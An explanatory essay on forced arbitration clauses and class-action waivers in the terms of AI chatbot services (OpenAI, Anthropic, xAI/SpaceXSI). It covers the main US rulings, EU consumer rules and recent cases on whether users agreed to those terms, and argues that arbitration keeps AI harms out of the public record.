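# Forced arbitration and the public record of AI harms

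## How a lawsuit creates a public record, and what arbitration changes

Arbitration is a private procedure in which a paid neutral person, rather than a judge or jury, decides a dispute, with almost no right to appeal. In forced arbitration, a customer or worker agrees to it in a standard contract before any dispute arises. Defenders call it mandatory or pre-dispute arbitration. In *Forced Arbitration in the Fortune 500*, Horton (2025) found that nearly 80 percent of the 500 largest US corporations require arbitration from at least some of their customers or workers. Many AI services also have arbitration clauses in their terms.

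Forced arbitration clauses affect more people than the two sides of a dispute, because arbitration adds very little to the public record of a harm. That record consists of court documents, official reports and the journalism based on them. Anyone can read the documents from a court case, and journalists, researchers and regulators use them to learn how a product failed.

### A lawsuit, step by step

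In a simple case, a man asks a chatbot whether he can combine two medicines, follows the answer and ends up in hospital. He believes the company sold a defective product and failed to warn him about the defect, so he sues. He is the plaintiff and the company is the defendant.

The suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened, which legal duties the company allegedly broke and what he wants. He can quote the chatbot conversation. The court clerk opens a docket, a dated list of every paper and order in the case, and from then on anyone can look the case up. Federal courts put their dockets online for a small fee, while access to state courts varies widely. At this point the public has only one side's allegations, which may be wrong, but the complaint identifies the company, the product and the kind of harm.

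The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true, for example because a chatbot's answer is not a "product" in the legal sense. Both sides file written arguments, and the judge normally gives a written ruling. These documents are all public, so a reader can learn how the company defends its design, but not yet whether the allegations are true.

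If the claim survives, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiff's lawyers can get internal test results, complaints from other users and staff emails. The public does not see most of this material, because the parties exchange it privately and judges often let them keep parts of it confidential. People outside the case can read it when one side attaches it to a later filing, typically a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. The exhibits to such a motion may be the first internal evidence that outsiders see.

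Most suits that get this far settle, and the parties usually keep the terms confidential. The docket then shows little about the settlement beyond a dismissal, but the earlier filings remain on it. These can range from only a complaint, if the suit settles in its first month, to thousands of pages, if it settles just before trial.

If the parties do not settle, the case goes to trial in open court, where witnesses testify in public and the jury announces its verdict. The losing side can appeal, and the appeals court may publish an opinion that becomes precedent, which lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow in later cases. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but they can read and cite it, as can lawyers at other companies that sell similar products.

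### The same claim in arbitration

If the chatbot's terms contain an arbitration clause, the man may never go to court. Procedures vary by contract, but the mobile-phone agreement in the U.S. Supreme Court case *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011) is a fair example. The customer first filled in a one-page notice of dispute. If AT&T did not resolve the dispute within 30 days, the customer could file a demand for arbitration. AT&T paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous. For claims of $10,000 or less, the customer could choose a hearing in person, by telephone or based only on written submissions.

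The demand serves the same purpose as a complaint, but it goes to an arbitration provider, an organisation such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA) or JAMS that administers arbitrations. There is no public docket. Once an arbitrator is appointed, the two sides may exchange some documents, usually far fewer than in court. Horton describes companies that used their clauses to limit discovery and make the proceedings confidential, and judges who refused to enforce some of those terms. The hearing takes place in a meeting room or on a call, without an audience. The arbitrator then issues a decision, called an award, which binds the two parties but does not have to be followed by judges or arbitrators in later cases.

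The losing party in an arbitration has few ways to challenge the result. In an ordinary appeal, the court decides questions of law afresh and corrects clear errors of fact. A federal court can set aside an arbitration award only for corruption or fraud, evident bias, or misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the contract gave. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Concepcion* that this review "focuses on misconduct rather than mistake". If an arbitrator misreads the law on defective products, the error will therefore normally stand, and the parties cannot agree to a wider review.

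Some records of arbitrated disputes do become public. The winner may ask a court to confirm the award, and a few state laws require arbitration providers to publish summary data on consumer cases. If a plaintiff sues despite the arbitration clause, the complaint is public, and so is the company's motion to compel arbitration, which asks the court to send the lawsuit to arbitration.

Horton gives an example from outside AI. Sheri Shelton, who had delivered orders for Walmart, sued the company for herself and 14,506 other drivers. She alleged 135,593 violations of California's labour code and asked for about $17.8 million. Walmart moved to compel arbitration. Its contract required drivers to bring claims one at a time and contained a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator, not the court, decide whether a dispute must be arbitrated. The judge granted the motion six months after Shelton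 filed. The complaint, the motion, the contract and the judge's order are in the court file, so Horton can cite them. The case then "vanished into a private tribunal", presumably as one driver's claim.

### Class actions and small claims

Shelton had filed a class action, in which one or a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. A judge must first certify the class, which involves checking that the claims are similar enough and that the named plaintiffs can properly represent the others. Most proposed classes fail to meet the requirements for certification. In a class action for money, the other members must receive notice and a chance to be heard or to opt out. The outcome binds everyone who stays in.

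Small claims depend on class actions because no lawyer can afford to spend thousands of dollars to recover $30 for one customer, but a million such claims add up to $30 million. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Dickinson, 2024) uses the term "nickel-and-dimers" for online operators that take small sums from many people, none of whom has enough at stake to sue. Class actions also produce a fuller record than single suits. Discovery covers the company's general practice, not just its dealings with one customer, and a judge must approve any class settlement, so its main terms are public.

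A class-action waiver is a contract term in which users give up the right to sue as a group or through a representative. Its effect depends on the size of each person's claim. The man in hospital may have a claim large enough to interest a lawyer on its own. But if a million subscribers each lost a few dollars to a misleading AI product, no single claim would be large enough, and with a waiver in force, quite possibly nobody would bring one in court or in arbitration.

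### The Federal Arbitration Act and three rulings

These clauses get their force from the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Before it, English and American courts routinely refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate. Congress declared such agreements "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract. This exception, called the saving clause, covers grounds such as fraud, duress, and unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a judge refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. Where a valid arbitration clause applies, the Act directs courts to pause the lawsuit and order arbitration.

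According to Horton, most experts believe that when Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act, it had in mind factual disputes between merchants and procedure in federal courts. In the 1980s the Supreme Court began to read the Act much more broadly. It applied the Act in state courts, gave it priority over conflicting state law and extended it to claims under statutes such as the antitrust laws. The Court reasoned that people who agree to arbitrate keep all their legal rights and pursue them in a different forum. Businesses then put arbitration clauses into consumer and employment contracts, and later added class-action waivers.

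In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free, and their suit became part of a proposed class action. California's highest court had earlier held that class-action waivers in take-it-or-leave-it consumer contracts were unconscionable when the sums were small and the customers alleged a deliberate scheme to cheat many people. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides this rule.

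Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that class procedures take away the informality that makes arbitration worthwhile. The AAA had opened 283 class arbitrations by September 2009, and none had produced a final award on the merits. Scalia also thought no company would accept the risk of a huge award with so little chance of appeal. He expected the Concepcions' claim to be resolved, because AT&T promised at least $7,500, plus double lawyers' fees, to any customer who won more than the company's last offer.

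Scalia wrote that the Act would obviously not allow a state court, for example, to require judicially supervised discovery in consumer arbitration on the theory that companies could otherwise hide their wrongdoing. He also listed confidentiality among the features that parties may choose. A state that tried to make arbitration more open by importing court procedures would therefore face the same obstacle as California's rule on waivers.

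Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed out that California treated class-action waivers the same way whether or not the contract mentioned arbitration, which is all the saving clause requires. He also thought the majority should have compared class arbitration with a class action in court, rather than with a single customer's arbitration. AT&T could avoid paying the $7,500 by paying the $30.22, and Breyer asked what rational lawyer would take such a case.

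**American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant (2013).** *Concepcion* left open whether a waiver could stand if it made a *federal* claim hopeless in practice. Merchants accused American Express of violating antitrust law by using its market power to impose excessive card fees. They showed that the necessary expert analysis would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while no single merchant could recover more than $38,549. The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the waiver anyway, by five votes to three.

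The merchants had relied on earlier statements by the Court that an arbitration clause must allow the "effective vindication" of federal rights. Scalia, again writing for the majority, read this narrowly. Under his reading, the rule would bar a clause that forbade a claim outright, and perhaps one that set impossibly high filing fees. But he reasoned that merchants still have the right to bring a claim even if it costs too much to prove. He added that people had enforced federal rights through individual suits long before the modern class action existed.

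Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *American Express Company v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (Kagan, 2013), replied that the Act favours arbitration, "not de facto immunity". She stressed that the waiver was only part of the problem. The contract also barred merchants from joining their claims and from recovering their costs if they won, and its confidentiality term kept them from sharing one expert report, which made the claim more expensive to prove. Such terms could matter for AI products too, since a plaintiff who alleges a defect in a complex model will probably need experts.

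**Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018).** The third ruling concerned workers. Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, sought unpaid overtime for himself and colleagues nationwide, although his contract required individual arbitration. Morris and workers in two related cases argued that the waivers were illegal under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid, and that the saving clause therefore applied.

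In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch held that the saving clause covers only defences that apply to any contract, whereas the workers objected specifically to individual arbitration. He read the labour statute as a law on unions and collective bargaining, found nothing in it about class actions, and would not infer that Congress had silently displaced the Arbitration Act. He called it debatable whether the result was good policy.

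Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2018), dissenting in *Epic Systems Corporation v. Lewis*, argued that joint lawsuits fit comfortably within the words "concerted activities", and that the federal labour board had protected them for over 75 years. Claims for unpaid wages are often too small to pursue alone, so Ginsburg warned that the cost-benefit balance for employers now "tips heavily in favor of skirting legal obligations", as quoted by the legal journalist Amy Howe in *Opinion analysis*.

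After these rulings, people who want to stay in court must show that they never agreed to the clause, that it does not cover their claim, or that it is unfair for a reason other than the loss of class procedures.

### The case for arbitration and the case against it

Supporters argue that arbitration gives ordinary people a remedy they can use. It is usually quicker and less formal than a lawsuit, and often cheaper. Consumer cases that the AAA decided on the merits in the first eight months of 2007 took six months on average. The trial judge in *Concepcion* thought the couple were better off under AT&T's terms than in a class action that might last years and get them a fraction of a few dollars. The law professor Samuel Estreicher, whom Horton quotes, likens a world without employment arbitration to Cadillacs for the few and rickshaws for the many. Supporters also point to safeguards. The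 main providers limit what a consumer pays and turn away cases under clauses that fail their fairness standards, judges can strike down harsh terms, and many contracts let people opt out within a month or two.

Critics reply that companies write the rules and the people bound by them rarely read them. Of the 582 forced arbitration clauses in Horton's study, 77 percent prohibit class actions and about half contain a term that some judges would find unconscionable. Critics argue that a fast individual hearing doesn't help the many people whose claims are too small to bring alone. Those who do win set no precedent, so the next customer with the same problem has to build a new case, often without knowing that anyone complained before. Critics raised a similar concern about sexual harassment at work, where confidential proceedings could let an offender avoid accountability and continue the harassment.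 A company that sells a faulty product can likewise resolve one private claim after another while other customers keep using the product.

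## What the terms of AI services say about disputes

The man who followed a chatbot's advice on his medicines might be able to go to court, depending largely on which chatbot he used. OpenAI's contract for ChatGPT sends most disputes to a private arbitrator. Anthropic's contract for its chatbot Claude designates the public courts of San Francisco for disputes. The company behind the chatbot Grok required arbitration in early 2025, then moved disputes to courts in Texas, and has since added arbitration as a fallback.

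### OpenAI's clause, part by part

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. People accept the terms by using the service, and children can do so from age 13 with a parent's permission. Businesses and developers have a separate contract, as do residents of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Teachers who use ChatGPT for Teachers accept OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which also provide for arbitration.

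The clause covers any claim "arising out of or relating to" the terms or the services. The words "relating to" make it broad enough to include the claim of the man in hospital, which would be based on product-liability law rather than breach of contract. The clause also covers claims that arose before the terms existed, so as worded it applies to someone who suffered harm in 2024 and kept using ChatGPT in 2026. It binds "you and OpenAI". Relatives and strangers harmed by a chatbot's output have usually agreed to nothing, so courts have to decide whether the clause affects them.

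A new user can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause by filling in an online form within 30 days of creating an account. Few people will be thinking about a lawsuit that soon. Users also get 30 days to reject any change to the arbitration terms, but those who do stay bound by the last version they accepted, so a user who missed the first deadline cannot get back to court this way. The opt-out seems not to cover the waivers of class actions and jury trials, because it applies to "arbitration" and the waivers are under a separate heading with no opt-out of their own. Someone who opts out in time can probably sue, but only alone and without a jury.

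OpenAI and the user must try to settle for 60 days before either can start an arbitration. The user begins by completing OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* form, identifying the product or feature involved and the category that best describes the dispute. During this period, either side can require a settlement conference, and the legal deadline for bringing the claim stops running. If a complaint ends at this stage, even an arbitration provider has no record of it. But OpenAI receives the complaints already sorted by product and type, which would be useful to anyone studying how its models fail.

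If the talks fail, the case goes to National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM), a private arbitration provider. A single arbitrator, who must be a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California, hears it by video if possible. OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous, but it does not promise a minimum payment like the one AT&T offered in *Concepcion*. Neither side may tell the arbitrator about settlement offers before the final award, but the clause contains no other confidentiality rule. The terms therefore allow a user to describe the whole case to a journalist, although companies often ask for silence as part of a settlement.

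Under OpenAI's terms, state or federal courts in San Francisco also decide whether the arbitration clause is enforceable and whether the class-action waiver is valid. Many companies use a delegation clause to give such questions to the arbitrator, as Walmart did in the Shelton case. OpenAI's approach means that arguments about the clause take place in open court and add to the public record, even if the claim then goes to private arbitration.

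OpenAI's terms make two exceptions to arbitration. Either side can bring an individual claim in a small-claims court, where the procedure is simple and the sums are modest. Either side can also ask a court to stop unauthorised use of the services or infringement of intellectual property. The second exception will mostly help OpenAI, for instance against someone who copies ChatGPT's output to train a competing model.

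Users must bring every claim individually, and the arbitrator can grant relief only to the person who brought it. The terms have a separate rule for public injunctions, which are court orders that make a company stop a practice for the benefit of the general public. If the man wanted a judge to order better warnings about medicines for all ChatGPT users, he would have to finish his own arbitration before going to court. The class waiver does not stop OpenAI from joining a class-wide settlement, so the company can still choose to settle with all its users at once.

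The rules change when the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 substantially similar demands within 90 days. NAM then groups the demands into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. This matters greatly in mass arbitration, where the same lawyers file hundreds or thousands of similar demands. For 1,000 claimants, there would be 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000. Batching also brings similar complaints before one arbitrator, who may notice a pattern that separate hearings would hide, but the award still goes only to the parties.

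Another provision shows that OpenAI most wants to avoid class arbitration. If a court strikes down part of the clause in a way that would allow a class case, the entire dispute section becomes unenforceable. OpenAI would then face a class action in court, with ordinary appeals, rather than class arbitration, with the risks that Justice Scalia described in *Concepcion*.

### The $100 cap

OpenAI's terms separately limit how much the company will pay, whether a judge or an arbitrator decides the case. The limit is the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose. A free user could recover at most $100, and a subscriber who paid $20 a month at most $240. The terms also exclude "consequential" damages, the losses that follow from a failure of the service, and "exemplary" damages, which punish especially bad conduct. OpenAI would presumably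 argue that the man's hospital bill is a consequential loss.

The cap applies only as far as the law permits. California's Civil Code, for example, voids contract terms that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, and courts are generally reluctant to let a standard contract limit compensation for bodily harm. A plaintiff can also argue that OpenAI's cap does not apply to injury claims, because it limits liability "under these Terms" and does not mention negligence or defective products.

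The cap and the arbitration clause may reinforce each other. If an arbitrator wrongly applied the cap to a serious injury, that would be a mistake of law, which courts normally cannot correct. The cap changes little for small losses, since a subscriber seeking a refund would rarely ask for more than a year's fees. It matters more for mid-sized losses, such as a few thousand dollars spent because of a false answer, since hardly any lawyer would take such a case if the cap were enforced.

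### Anthropic's clause

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, apply California law to disputes and give exclusive jurisdiction to the state or federal courts in San Francisco. They contain no arbitration clause, class-action waiver or jury-trial waiver, so a Claude user can file a public complaint, seek Anthropic's internal documents in discovery and ask a judge to certify a class.

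Anthropic asks more of its users than OpenAI does in several other respects. It caps its liability at the greater of $100 or six months' fees, so a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, half as much as from OpenAI. It excludes liability for direct as well as indirect damages, and both the exclusion and the cap expressly apply to negligence. Individual users agree to cover Anthropic's losses and legal costs from claims connected with their use of the service, which OpenAI requires only of businesses. Users also waive claims under the laws of other jurisdictions. If a court enforces that waiver, they could lose claims under their home state's consumer-protection law. Users who want to sue must do so in San Francisco, even if they live in another state and the claim is small.

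A contract can have terms that are unfavourable to users and still allow disputes to be heard in public courts. For outsiders who want to learn about harmful model behaviour, the forum and the absence of a class-action waiver matter more than the size of the liability cap, because even a plaintiff who recovers very little creates a court file. The cap still matters because it affects whether anyone sues at all.

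### How Grok's terms changed

The developer of Grok has traded as xAI, SpaceXAI and now SpaceXSI. Its dispute clause has changed at least as often as its name.

xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective April 7, 2025, resembled OpenAI's. After 60 days of informal talks, disputes went to a single arbitrator under the AAA's expedited procedures, and users could opt out by email within 30 days. The clause was stricter on two points. A complete delegation clause gave the arbitrator every question about the agreement's validity, including whether it existed at all. And any relief the arbitrator granted "may not affect other users". An arbitrator who found that Grok gave dangerous advice could award one person money, but could not order a change to the product that everyone uses.

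The company then dropped arbitration. An undated version of xAI's *Terms of Service* named only the state and federal courts in Tarrant County, Texas. By April 10, 2026, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) had added Wichita County, so the company switched to Texas courts in the 12 months after April 7, 2025. xAI kept the class-action waiver and removed the opt-out along with the arbitration clause it had applied to. The April 2026 terms also gave users only one year to bring a federal claim and two years to bring a state claim.

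SpaceXSI brought arbitration back later in 2026 as a fallback. The clause appears in the October 12 version of its *Terms of Service* (2026), so the company added it between April 10 and that date. The version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) last updated on October 27 still sends disputes to court in Tarrant or Wichita County. But if a court finds this choice of forum unenforceable "for any reason", the dispute goes to AAA arbitration in Tarrant County, before a retired federal judge.

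This fallback requires much more secrecy than OpenAI's clause. Unless the law requires disclosure, neither the parties nor the arbitrator may reveal "the existence, content, or results" of an arbitration without the consent of all parties. The arbitrator may not issue injunctions or combine claims, and each side pays its own costs unless the other acted frivolously or in bad faith. The AAA might refuse to run a consumer case on these terms because of its fairness standards.

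The two stages together give a Grok user who wants a public hearing good reason not to challenge the requirement to sue in Texas. If a user in Oregon persuades a judge that this requirement is unfair, her case goes to confidential arbitration under the contract, also in Texas, rather than to a court closer to home.

SpaceXSI's terms are also unusually broad in covering disputes over content that *other* people create with the service. If a woman's neighbour used Grok to make a fake nude image of her, the terms of her own Grok account could require her to bring her case in a Texas court. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, describes a roughly similar dispute under the terms of X, the social network through which many people use Grok. Ashley St. Clair sought an emergency order in New York, alleging that Grok had generated explicit images of her. Elon Musk's side then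 sued her in Texas, relying on the terms she had accepted when she opened an X account.

People who use Grok inside X are bound by X's terms, not SpaceXSI's. X's terms have also become stricter, and since September 2026 they have required users to waive class actions and jury trials (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds new anti-lawsuit provision to terms of service*).

SpaceXSI's exclusions of liability are also broader than OpenAI's. The company excludes compensation for "emotional or reputational harm", which people might well allege against a chatbot or an image generator, and disclaims responsibility for personal injury. It caps liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. That amount includes all payments, not just those from the last six or 12 months, so a long-standing subscriber could recover more than under the other two contracts. The cap does not apply to wilful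 misconduct or gross negligence, an exception missing from the company's April 2025 terms.

Such frequent changes make it hard for users to know what they have agreed to. SpaceXSI treats continued use as acceptance of new terms and promises only to update the date at the top of the page. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially disadvantage users. Old versions can matter for years, because a court may have to work out what a person saw when they signed up. Goldman reports that in October 2026 a federal judge refused to send a dispute over Grok subscriptions to arbitration because the sign-up page had not shown the terms conspicuously enough.

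The table sets the contracts side by side. The cap in each case is the greater of the two amounts.

| Terms | Effective or last updated | Where disputes go | Class-action waiver | Opt-out from arbitration | Liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | Arbitration with NAM; small-claims court allowed | Yes | Within 30 days | $100 or 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic | October 8, 2025 | Courts in San Francisco | No | No arbitration clause | $100 or six months' fees |
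| xAI | April 7, 2025 | Arbitration with the AAA; small-claims court allowed | Yes | Within 30 days | $100 or fees paid |
| xAI | April 10, 2026 | Courts in Texas | Yes | No arbitration clause | $100 or fees paid |
| SpaceXSI | October 27, 2026 | Courts in Texas; confidential AAA arbitration as fallback | Yes | None | $100 or fees paid, except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence |

xAI's move to Texas shows that a company can give up arbitration and keep the class-action waiver. A Grok user with a serious injury can now sue in public, which is a real gain for the public record. Subscribers who each lost a few dollars gain little, because they still cannot sue as a group.

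### Why European users get different terms

xAI's arbitration clause never applied to European consumers. The April 2025 terms exempted them from the whole dispute section and let them sue in their own country's courts, mainly because of the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive.

The directive applies to contract terms that a business wrote in advance and a consumer could not negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides to the consumer's disadvantage. An annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that hinder consumers from taking legal action, particularly by requiring them to take disputes exclusively to arbitration not covered by legal provisions, and those that limit a company's liability when its acts or omissions kill or injure a consumer. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but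 the rest of the contract normally stays in force.

The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a mobile-phone contract in *Mostaza Claro* (2006), five years before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Concepcion*. A Spanish phone company took a customer to arbitration for ending her subscription early. She argued her case and objected to the arbitration clause only after she lost. The Court of Justice held that a national court must still set aside the award if the clause was unfair. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act largely prevents states from protecting consumers in this way. The UK kept the European rules when it left the EU, and its Arbitration Act automatically treats an arbitration clause in a consumer contract as unfair for claims of up to £5,000.

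In its April 2025 terms, xAI accepted no responsibility to American users for personal injury "of any nature whatsoever" resulting from their use of the service. In the same document, it did not limit its liability to UK consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

As late as April 2026, Grok's terms let European users sue in their home country. SpaceXSI's October 2026 terms require them to sue in Ireland, "to the extent permitted by law", while the company may still sue users in the country where they live. EU rules generally let consumers sue at home when a business directs its services to their country, and a contract signed before the dispute cannot take this right away. The Irish clause will therefore probably fail if an EU consumer challenges it, but it may discourage people who don't know that from suing.

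Europe's rules keep disputes in court, but they do not guarantee the kind of public record that American courts produce. In many European countries, outsiders cannot freely read a case file, and the parties exchange far fewer documents before trial than in the United States.

### OpenAI's agreement with job applicants

A lawsuit by a former employee can reveal facts that no customer could find, such as why a model behaved as it did and whether managers had any warning. OpenAI's undated *Arbitration Agreement* for job applicants sends most such suits to arbitration. People agree to it by submitting an application. It covers disputes about the application and, if OpenAI hires them, about their employment and dismissal. Covered claims include whistleblowing, retaliation, and health and safety.

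Suppose OpenAI fired a safety researcher who had objected to a model's release, and the researcher claimed retaliation. In court, the complaint would be public on the first day. Under the agreement, the researcher would send OpenAI a written demand and wait through a 30-day "cooling off period", during which either side could require a settlement meeting. A private arbitrator would decide the case, and JAMS, an arbitration provider, would administer it if the two sides could not agree on an arbitrator.

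The procedure is more extensive than in many consumer arbitrations. Each side may request documents, ask ten written questions, and question three fact witnesses and the other side's experts under oath. The arbitrator can allow more discovery and must explain the award in a written opinion covering the facts and the law. OpenAI pays the arbitrator's fees and all but the ordinary filing fee. But the award is not binding in any other employee's case. Employees may not combine their claims or join a class action, and they agree that they are not entitled to notice of one that involves covered claims.

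The agreement allows applicants and employees to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the police, and the agencies may investigate and award remedies. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who file claims with these agencies. Employees may also speak publicly about claims of discrimination, harassment, retaliation or sexual abuse. A 2022 federal act lets people with sexual assault or harassment claims choose to go to court instead of arbitration, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does the same for certain whistleblowers who report corporate fraud. A researcher who warned about a dangerous model, rather than fraud on investors, might well fall outside the Sarbanes-Oxley protection. The researcher could still alert an agency or describe the retaliation to a reporter, but internal emails obtained in the arbitration would not reach a public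 docket unless someone later filed them in court.

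## When courts send AI claims to arbitration

If the man with the two medicines sues despite the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms, the case stays in court unless OpenAI files a motion to compel arbitration. The judge must then settle up to five questions. Did the user and the company form a contract? Does it bind the person suing, and can the company rely on it? Does the clause cover this kind of claim? Should the judge or the arbitrator decide whether it does? Has the company lost its right to arbitrate by fighting in court first?

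Companies are most vulnerable on the first question because they have to prove that an agreement exists. Judges resolve doubts about the scope of a clause in favour of arbitration, but not doubts about whether anyone agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, explained this distinction in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026).

### Did the user agree?

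Almost nobody signs a chatbot's terms, so judges look at what the screen showed and what the user did. California courts distinguish four designs, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes in *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* With a browsewrap, the company links to its terms somewhere on the page and treats browsing as agreement. A sign-in wrap is a notice that signing up means accepting the linked terms. A clickwrap requires users to tick a box or click "I agree", and a scrollwrap requires them to scroll through the full text first. Courts rarely enforce browsewraps and usually enforce clickwraps and scrollwraps, so the hard cases involve sign-in wraps. A sign-in wrap binds a user who never read the terms only if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user did something that clearly showed agreement.

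Grok's sign-up page failed this test twice in 2026. The first case, *Skaggs v. X.AI*, concerned the clause that sends disputes to Texas courts, but the test is the same for arbitration. Austin Skaggs, a Californian, alleged that xAI had disclosed users' private queries to third parties. He wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had typed queries into Grok's website.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes the page he saw in September 2025. The page had a black background and the heading "Create your account" above four buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. The buttons were followed by a line for existing users and then empty space. A line of small grey text at the very bottom stated that users agreed to the terms by continuing, with the links in white.

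xAI called this notice "a prominent banner". Judge Beth Labson Freeman disagreed on August 13, 2026. She reasoned that a new user picks one button and has no reason to read on, especially since the next line is for existing users. White links beside light grey text hardly stand out either. Grok's chat page also had a notice, but it was at the bottom of the screen, far below the box where people type, and its links were not underlined. Freeman did accept one of xAI's points: someone who opens an optional account and uses it for months should expect some terms to apply. That did not make the notice visible.

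Judge Noël Wise followed this reasoning on October 22 in *Rose v. X.AI*, which did concern arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), Devin Rose opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 in July for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version. He alleges that the subscription renewed automatically and that xAI charged him $30 a month for three more months because he could not work out how to cancel. xAI argued that its page was uncluttered and that a reasonable user would see the whole column. Wise replied that the companies in the cases xAI cited had also made users explicitly acknowledge the terms. If she had granted xAI's motion, Rose would have had to arbitrate over about $90 on his own. He can now try to represent other subscribers in court.

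Small differences in design can change whether a court enforces a company's terms. xAI cited five earlier rulings that had enforced its own or X's choice of court, but Freeman found that none of them helped it. In two, the plaintiffs admitted that they had seen the terms, and in another the links were blue and placed between the buttons. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (May 2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania required plaintiffs who had clicked through a newer screen to arbitrate, but not one who had used only an older screen, according to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026).

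ChatGPT's notice of its terms could be open to challenge. OpenAI tells visitors at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page that they agree to the terms by messaging the chatbot. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that someone can type and send a question without looking there, so a judge might treat the notice like a browsewrap. This argument would be weaker for people who accepted the terms on a clearer screen when they opened an account.

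Companies can easily close this route to court. The law professor Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the necessary changes to Grok's page would be "trivially easy". xAI could put the notice above the buttons or, better, require a second click. The two Grok rulings therefore help people who signed up on the old page much more than those who will sign up on a corrected one.

A company can also make its arbitration clause unenforceable by reserving too much freedom to change it. Goldman describes *Trimble v. Entrata*, in which tenants had ticked a box accepting the terms of a rent-payment site. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states refused to compel arbitration because the company could rewrite the terms at any time without notifying anyone. Under Maryland law, that meant its promise to arbitrate was not binding. Grok's developer, which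 promises only to update the date at the top of its terms, might face the same objection in states with similar law.

It can also be unclear whether people who signed up long ago are bound by newer terms. Four people are suing xAI in San José over sexualised images that they say Grok made of them, and xAI wants to move the case to Texas. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, xAI argues that the three who use X each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has not shown which sign-up screen each user saw, and that one opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future versions.

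### Can the terms bind a child?

In most states, a person under 18 can make a contract and later cancel it, which lawyers call disaffirming it. Despite this rule, courts in several recent cases enforced arbitration clauses against teenagers because a parent had accepted the terms or because the child had kept using the product.

In *A.A. v. Roku*, six children under 13 alleged that Roku, a maker of streaming devices, had collected their voice recordings, locations and viewing histories and used them for advertising. Their parents had opened the accounts and ticked a box accepting the terms. On May 14, 2026, Judge Wise, who later ruled for Rose, sent all six children's claims to arbitration. National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) explains that she relied on equitable estoppel, which lets a court hold people to a contract they did not sign if it would be unfair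 to let them escape it. The children had used the service through their parents' accounts, and she thought people could otherwise avoid a contract by having someone else open the account. The families cited a 2021 ruling about Ring's home cameras, which limited the doctrine to contracts for things such as medical care and school activities. Wise joined a growing number of judges who think that ruling limits the doctrine too much.

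The gaming platform Roblox won in a similar way in February 2026. A girl identified as R.G. and her parents accused it of collecting data improperly. Roblox's sign-up page, unlike Grok's, mentioned "the arbitration clause" by name in a notice directly under the button. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that R.G. had shown by suing that she wished to disaffirm the contract. But she had kept using Roblox until September 2025, months after the lawsuit began, and the judge held that she could not enjoy the contract's benefits while rejecting its obligations. He also held that her parents' agreement bound her.

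Schools often choose the software and accept its terms, which further complicates the question of who agreed to arbitrate. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*, three mothers in Kansas accused an educational software company of collecting and selling data about them and their children. IXL argued that the school districts had accepted the arbitration clause on the parents' behalf. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in April 2026. It found that the schools had claimed authority only to consent to data collection, and that a school's own statement could not prove that the parents had given it any authority. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law on children's online privacy, also told the court that this law does not bind parents to arbitration.

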